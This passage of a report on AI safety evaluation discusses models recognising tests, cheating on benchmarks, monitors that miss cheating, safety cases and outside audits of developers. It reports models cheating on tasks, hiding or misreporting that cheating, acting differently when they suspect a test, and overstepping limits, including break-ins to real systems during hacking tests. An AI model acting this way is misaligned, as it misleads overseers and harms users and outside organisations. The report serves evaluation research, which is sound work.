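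Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. They treat the result as an upper limit, since a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. This limit assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The *t* and *f* in the formula describe suspicions a model forms unprompted, which may be much less accurate.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

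Nayan and colleagues also tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without an added line about the setting. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the models were told the situation was real, and to 13.2% when they were told a grader would assess the response.

The "real" line lowered compliance slightly more than the "graded" line did, whereas it should have raised compliance if models simply behaved well under test and badly in use. Perhaps both lines make a model more careful by suggesting that the answer matters. The effects also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and added line had a statistically significant effect, but in one model compliance fell by 44.3 points.

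In a separate experiment on one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the researchers presented 2,587 tasks as either real or hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when tasks were presented as hypothetical. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, so compliance barely changed. A test that seems hypothetical will therefore make this model look less careful than it is. Nayan and colleagues describe benchmark scores as "optimistic upper bounds" on safety, which fits their result for the "graded" line but not this one.

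Altering the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B also gave an unexpected result. Pushing it toward the pattern associated with real use lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, and pushing it toward the pattern associated with tests raised the rate by the same amount. Random changes of the same size had neither effect. Models that were better at recognising tests were also less affected by how a harmful request was framed (a correlation of −0.79). This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from the simple version of the argument.

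These are small open models, and larger ones may behave differently. In 2025 Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training. According to Li and colleagues, the rate at which the model voiced a suspicion of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over that period. Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity linked to such suspicions, and the model's behaviour on safety matters shifted. This kind of intervention is better evidence for the second premise than a correlation, though the suppressed activity may also have carried other information, such as how realistic a scenario seemed.

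Other researchers have found much weaker effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these experiments. Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements of test awareness in the written reasoning of open models, and found at most small effects on the answers. This doesn't rule out a larger effect from suspicions that a model never writes down. Abdelnabi and Salem found that making models more or less aware of tests changed their behaviour in amounts and directions that varied between models.

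The most direct support for this report's argument comes from a quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which gave Claude models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

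peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this comparison used only one task. The 34% may even be too low as an estimate of what Fable 5.2 does when it suspects nothing, since it may have suspected a test in some of those runs. But a drop of 27 points is far larger than the average effects in Nayan and colleagues' models, and it is in the direction that should worry testers.

Anthropic's audit of the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that awareness of being tested often influences what the model does. The company used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model rated each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the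 effect's direction or size. The 43% would include both transcripts in which the model refuses because it suspects a trap and transcripts in which it complies because nothing seems to be at stake.

Since the effect differs so much between models, testers can't correct for awareness by subtracting a standard amount from every safety score. They would have to run the same test on each new model with and without signs that it is a test.

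### Suspicions that models don't voice

Companies often measure test awareness by counting how many times a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. A falling count is hard to interpret because the model may suspect tests less often, or it may only mention its suspicions less often.

Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5, but its awareness of testing seems to have been higher. Donnelly and colleagues report that AISI looked for spontaneous mentions of testing and also asked the models afterwards. Mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, while the share of tests the models recognised when asked rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness far less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns in its system card that this could mean either less awareness or better concealment, according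 to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could settle such cases. To have something to check the tools against, they trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a § sign in its answer whenever it classified its situation as a test, but not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of tool, including ten simple classifiers and another language model trained to answer questions about internal activity. They gave the tools no information about what the sign meant, and none could reliably predict when it would appear.

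The modified model also marked some kinds of test far more often than others. With no hints about its situation, it marked 90.8% of questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but none of the harmful requests from HarmBench. When the instructions identified the conversation as an evaluation, it marked 94.3% of the HarmBench requests. If ordinary models resemble it, they may recognise capability tests much more easily than tests made up of harmful requests. That would be reassuring for refusal benchmarks, but this is one model with unusual training, and the sign may not appear every time the model detects a possible test.

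Testers can also try to make tests harder to recognise. In a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, it takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model respond instead. Li and colleagues tried something similar and found that some traces of the earlier model remained. Even after a new model had replaced the last nine messages, the ratings still depended on which model had written the original.

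### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's cheating made the result nearly meaningless. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

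METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

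The scoring rules give different results because they measure different things. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task properly twice, fails twice without cheating, and passes six times by cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 20%. Discarding those runs gives two successes out of four, or 50%, and counting them as successes gives 80%. Since the time horizon is set at a 50% success rate, the same ten attempts could put this task beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it, or well within it.

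METR usually counts cheating as failure, which measures how often the model delivers a proper solution when cheating is possible. This figure matters to a company that wants working software, because a faked solution is useless to it. But the rule can underestimate the model's ability, since some of the six cheating runs might have ended in a proper solution if no shortcut had been available.

Discarding the runs in which a model cheated measures how well it does when it doesn't cheat. That would be a fair estimate of its ability if it cheated at random, but a model may cheat mainly when it gets stuck. The remaining runs would then be the easier ones, and the estimate would be too high. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding these runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

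If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model can pass by any means, which mostly reflects how easy the test is to cheat on. That could still interest someone worried about hacking, since hacking involves getting around a system's rules, but cheating in a test environment isn't the same as doing 270 hours of software engineering.

If the model in the example had been unable to cheat, its success rate would have been between 20% (if all six of those attempts had failed) and 80% (if all had succeeded). Likewise, METR's lowest and highest estimates are rough limits on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do honestly. At about 11 and 270 hours, they are too far apart to be much use for a release decision.

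METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement, because the test was meant to detect a model that departed from the trend. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

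### How often models cheat

Training can reward such tricks, and cheating is now common enough that several organisations measure it directly.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, examined hacking tests with rules on what a model may do. No prompt told the models to cheat, but all five tried to at least some of the time. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, close to the 11.4% of its predecessor GPT-5.5, so it didn't stand out as it had in METR's tests.

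AISI saw no clear link between capability and cheating and thinks that training methods matter more, although a sample of five models from two companies could easily be too small to show a link. Its figures count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones. AISI manually reviews transcripts before it publishes capability scores and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those scores.

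The largest published comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and kept the test items private to keep them out of training data. A model's cheating rate is the share of its runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

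| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is much too large to be due to chance, but small differences are weak evidence that the models really differ. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. A customer whose work resembled that scenario could see cheating far more often than the average suggests.

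Gray Swan counts more behaviour as cheating than METR does, including overstepping in ordinary work. In one run, an agent freeing up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's rates therefore can't be compared directly with AISI's. Even tests with similar aims can give different results. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's results, but on peralice's unfinished benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

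Small changes in a test's wording can also affect whether a model appears to cheat. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was told it was taking a test of its chess ability. The model relied on outside help in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, so he added a definition limiting the test to the model's own reasoning. The model then used no help in any of five attempts. Few human players would have misread the original instruction, but the result suggests that some of what testers record as cheating is a misunderstanding that clearer rules would prevent.

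All these rates include only the cheating that someone noticed. AISI found that asking the models about it didn't work well, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and sometimes didn't mention it. Their written reasoning often left it out too. AISI used another language model to read the transcripts and treats the resulting counts as minimums.

Such monitors still miss a lot. Meta tested several on 169 long transcripts in which people had marked every command that involved cheating, typically one command among hundreds. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports that the best of them, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88. F1 combines the share of cheating a monitor finds (*R*) with the share of its alarms that are correct (*P*):

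F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A monitor with this score might miss about a third of the cheating commands, and about a third of the commands it flags might be innocent. This test was harder than deciding whether a run contained any cheating, because the monitor had to find the exact command. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a monitor by planting shortcuts in its tasks, so that a program can detect when a model uses one. However, this measures only the use of planted shortcuts, and a model might recognise them as bait.

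### Cheating as evidence about propensity

A run in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated is poor evidence of how well the model can program, but it directly shows what the model did when a shortcut was available. Testers who delete such runs without reporting them lose that information. They could instead report the cheating rate and the rules the model had received alongside the capability score.

A model may cheat more often on tests than in ordinary use. Tests may offer more opportunities to cheat, and a task that seems artificial may make breaking the rules seem harmless. OpenAI estimated from its employees' real coding tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of cases. According to Transformer, GPT-5.5 did so much less often. OpenAI's figure covers different behaviour from AISI's 12.6%, but it suggests that the model also disregarded limits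 outside tests.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring. OpenAI had caught and reported incidents of cheating and concealment, which METR took as a sign that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. However, OpenAI might still miss a model that cheats more carefully. METR acknowledges this, and says it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

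To avoid treating high cheating rates as proof of misconduct and low ones as proof of concealment, evaluators need evidence that would distinguish honest models from careful cheats. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to do this properly. A simpler partial check is to compare how often a model cheats with and without signs that it is being tested. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in about 0.8% of runs either way, that low rate would be much more reassuring. Claude Fable 5.2 did badly on this check in peralice's experiment, so its 4.1% cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests may understate how often it cheats when it does not suspect a test.

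The automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, but the model's descriptions of its work seemed so honest that peralice at first thought the grader was faulty. When peralice looked more closely, the numbers in the model's code didn't match the ones it had reported.

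## Using imperfect scores in release decisions and rules

Companies have to decide which models to release even though every kind of test has flaws. Whether a flawed test is better than none depends on how much people think a pass proves and what they would do without the test.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous fault, and a test catches half of the faulty models but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. If 1,000 models take the test, 50 of the 100 faulty ones and 855 of the 900 sound ones pass. Of the 905 models that pass, 50 are faulty, so a pass lowers the probability that a model is faulty from 10% to about 5.5%.

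In general, let *r* be the share of models with the fault, *c* the share of faulty models the test catches, and *w* the share of sound models it wrongly flags. Bayes' theorem gives

risk after a pass = *r*(1 − *c*) / [*r*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)]

Someone who believes the test catches 95% of faulty models will use 0.95 for *c* and arrive at a risk of about 0.6%.

That mistake would change the decision of a company that releases only models with less than a 1% risk of being faulty. The company would release all 905 models that pass, expecting about five to be faulty when 50 are. If it had the correct figure, it would hold those models back or look for more evidence.

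The same test is useful to a company that rates it correctly. It finds 50 faulty models, which the company can repair, and further tests can reduce the risk from the others. If the company has four tests this good and they miss different faults, a model that passes all four has a risk of about 0.8%. But if all four contain only blunt requests in English, a model that fails only in Hindi role-plays will pass every one, and passing all four may be little better evidence of safety than passing one. Extra tests also produce more false alarms, since about 19% of sound models would fail at least one of the four.

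To bring the risk below 1% on its own, a test would have to catch more than 91% of faulty models. A developer could check whether it does by running it on models she knows to be faulty. Even if the test caught every one, she would need 34 such models to be 95% confident that it met that threshold. Few companies probably have 34 dangerous models that went wrong by accident. They can train faulty models on purpose, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, draws partly on experience with "adversarially-designed training processes". But deliberately planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

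### Flawed tests and no tests

Suppose one company would release all 1,000 models if it had no test. The test cuts the number of faulty models it releases from 100 to 50, even if the company greatly overrates the test. Another company would release nothing without evidence that the risk was below 1%. If that company overrates the test, the number of faulty models it releases rises from zero to 50. The first company is probably more realistic, because competition makes it expensive to hold back a finished model.

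A flawed test can also do harm by replacing a better safeguard. Suppose monitoring after release would stop 70% of faulty models before they did serious damage. With monitoring alone, 30 of the 100 faulty models do serious damage. If the company drops monitoring because the models passed the test, 50 do. With both the test and monitoring, 15 do.

Benchmarks are also easy to repeat and check. An expert who spends a week attacking a chatbot may find faults that no fixed list of requests would reveal, but nobody can repeat that week exactly on a rival's chatbot. Anyone can run 100 public benchmark items on both chatbots for little money, and outsiders can check the items for mistakes. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists many faults in benchmarks but still calls them "indispensable". It recommends reporting capability, resistance to attacks and the company's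 openness separately, because a single safety score would hide the differences.

Tests that err on the side of raising alarms also cause problems. In the example, 95 models fail the test and 45 of them are sound. If only 1% of models had the fault, the test would flag about 5 faulty models and 50 sound ones, so ten out of eleven alarms would be false. That many false alarms would delay useful models and may lead people to ignore the real ones.

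When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of the model's hacking ability, while it worked on reducing its filters' false alarms. The filters presumably blocked more requests from people doing legitimate security work as a result.

### How Anthropic applies its thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model could do in the world, which no benchmark measures directly. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card gives these judgements and reasons:

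| Question | Anthropic's judgement | Main evidence in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help make known chemical or biological weapons? | Treats it as able to | Results close to those of Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Could it help make novel ones? | No | It still had several weaknesses that had ruled this out for Mythos 5.1 |
| Can it replace Anthropic's researchers, or has AI doubled the pace of development? | No | Staff still do much that it can't, and internal measures show no sustained doubling due to AI |
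| Could misalignment cause a catastrophe? | The risk is low | The argument in the August Risk Report |

The weapons judgements rely heavily on comparing test results with those of an older model. This works only if the tests can detect the improvements that matter. On a saturated test, even a much more dangerous model could look only modestly different from its predecessor.

Benchmarks help less with the research threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated and that the company seemed less sure of its "low" rating for this risk. Even without saturation, a coding score can't show whether AI has doubled the pace of research, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 40% of a team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The team's work now takes 0.6 + 0.04, or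 64%, of the time it used to, so the team is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the team would be only about 1.7 times as fast. The company also has to estimate how quickly the work would have gone without AI, which is harder because it may also be hiring people and buying computers.

Similarly, in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if it helped each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would.

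The effect of a threshold depends on what a company has promised to do when a model crosses it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a dispute over such promises between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the thresholds, had dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company could use that flexibility to disregard a score it has good reason to distrust, but also to disregard one that is merely inconvenient.

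### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has several times agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the evidence for them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

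METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. That evidence came too late to justify the release decision.

In October, METR published a review of a different claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the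 company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

In terms of the formula, Anthropic's models had passed, but METR didn't know what value to give *c*. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capability, the conclusion could be false for a more capable model with the same alignment scores.

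Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

METR had much better access for its next assessment. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

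Readers can't fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list much of what it had to leave out. The redacted evidence was often ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. The report gives sceptics little new evidence to examine, though readers who trust METR still have a reason to believe its conclusion.

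### What an outside evaluator can learn in ten days

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to it for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. One was a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

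METR didn't try to assess the model's alignment or verify whether the model was below any of Anthropic's thresholds. In the system card's summary, Anthropic says that external testing produced findings "consistent with" its judgement that the model was below the research threshold. METR's work supports that judgement to some extent, since a very strong result would have counted against it. But a model slightly above the threshold might have produced similar results.

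A short test is better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

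For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR could not have run that many benchmarks in the ten business days it had access to the model. The scores let a small organisation compare the model with its predecessors, but METR had to trust that Anthropic had run the tests properly. It also ran a few tests of its own.

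METR (2026) published its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 after releasing the fuller November assessment, which it recommended to readers who wanted a broader view. A short evaluation is therefore most useful as an early warning. An alarming result gives a company good reason to delay the release, but without one the company still needs other evidence that the model is safe.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long used them for nuclear plants and railways. For an AI model, a benchmark score can support one premise, and whoever writes the safety case has to explain how that premise leads to the conclusion. Kane's approach to validity requires much the same explanation.

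Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt at such an argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. They published the argument with an internal review and a review by METR.

The August *Risk Report* divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four reasons for the third claim, and only one is its assessment of the models' alignment. The others are its experience with earlier models, its adversarial training experiments and how it trained these models. In further claims, Anthropic argues that safeguards would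 probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned.

When a company writes its argument out like this, readers can see how much of it would still hold if they rejected the alignment tests. But several premises may fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests have missed a misaligned model, and a 20% chance that monitoring would fail to stop it. If these failures are independent, the risk is 1%. But a model that can recognise and pass a test may also be good at evading monitors. If monitoring would fail 80% of the time against such a model, the risk is 4%.

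Anthropic acknowledges in the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. METR (2026) raised the same possibility as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, which covered the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

A company's risk rating can also differ from the one its written argument supports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in which models misbehaved during hacking tests. But it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The extra caution seems sensible, but Anthropic evidently didn't base the rating on those arguments alone.

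The episode in that headline shows why a safety case needs premises about how a company operates its models. The security commentary on the August report mentions an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters that the company had not noticed. A model's good score with its filters on is not evidence that the company has switched them on.

Kasneci and Kasneci want safety cases to include measurements taken over time under realistic working conditions. These could reveal faults that build up slowly, but a company that releases a model soon after finishing it won't have months of data by then.

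Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing safety claims is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a model with good reported scores on alignment benchmarks has merely been trained to do well on those tests. An auditor can confirm that a company calculated its scores correctly, but those scores may still be poor evidence of alignment.

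### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they are meeting their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means the results should be correct for the test conditions, be a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere, and come out the same when someone repeats the test. The code doesn't specify how far behaviour in use may differ from behaviour in a test, so a company and a regulator could still disagree about whether a benchmark is good enough.

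The US federal standards agency NIST released draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary, so a company can release a model without following it.

Setting a pass mark in law would be difficult because developers judge answers differently and let attackers try different numbers of times. Ulurmak and Kurban found no broad safety protocol that developers of leading models apply consistently. Suppose a rule required chatbots to withstand every attempt on at least 95% of harmful requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a chatbot would pass with five attempts per request and fail with six. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore want testers to set the number of attempts in advance.

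### Remedies and their costs

No remedy fixes every fault, so it makes sense to choose one according to what is wrong with the test.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private items | Models or developers learn the test | Outsiders can't check the items for mistakes |
| Outside audits | Companies have an interest in good results | Auditors need staff, time and access to secrets |
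| Validation against incidents | Good scores may not predict safe behaviour | People have to find incidents, often after harm has occurred |
| Stated limits | Readers overrate a pass | The company has to make a weaker claim |

Keeping test items private does not fix a bad judge or a poor choice of requests. It may let those faults last longer, because fewer people can notice them.

Outside audits depend on the auditor's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too many social ties to Anthropic and too few staff, with about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands. Anthropic could also end METR's access at any time. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it free access and tokens. Gyges points out that the tokens are worth a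 lot of money.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. It also gave up any veto over publishing their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The arrangement gives METR more access but no legal authority over the company. METR's harsh review of the misalignment argument is some evidence that its ties to Anthropic don't stop it from criticizing the company, especially since Anthropic could have blocked that review. A stronger test would be a finding that gave Anthropic reason to cancel a profitable release.

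Validating scores against incidents takes a lot of searching. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts the first search had missed.

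Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. That is reassuring, but finding all four known incidents shows with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of such cases.

The incidents also made earlier test results easier to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already found both tendencies in tests and described them in earlier system cards, but readers couldn't have known that these tendencies would contribute to real break-ins.

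Making tests more realistic can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests, which protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic.

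Stating a test's limits takes much less work and addresses the mistake in the first example. The developer could publish her refusal score with a note that all the requests were blunt and in English, and that the test had caught only five of the ten faulty models she tried it on. A buyer who read the note would have no reason to assume the test catches 95% of faulty models.
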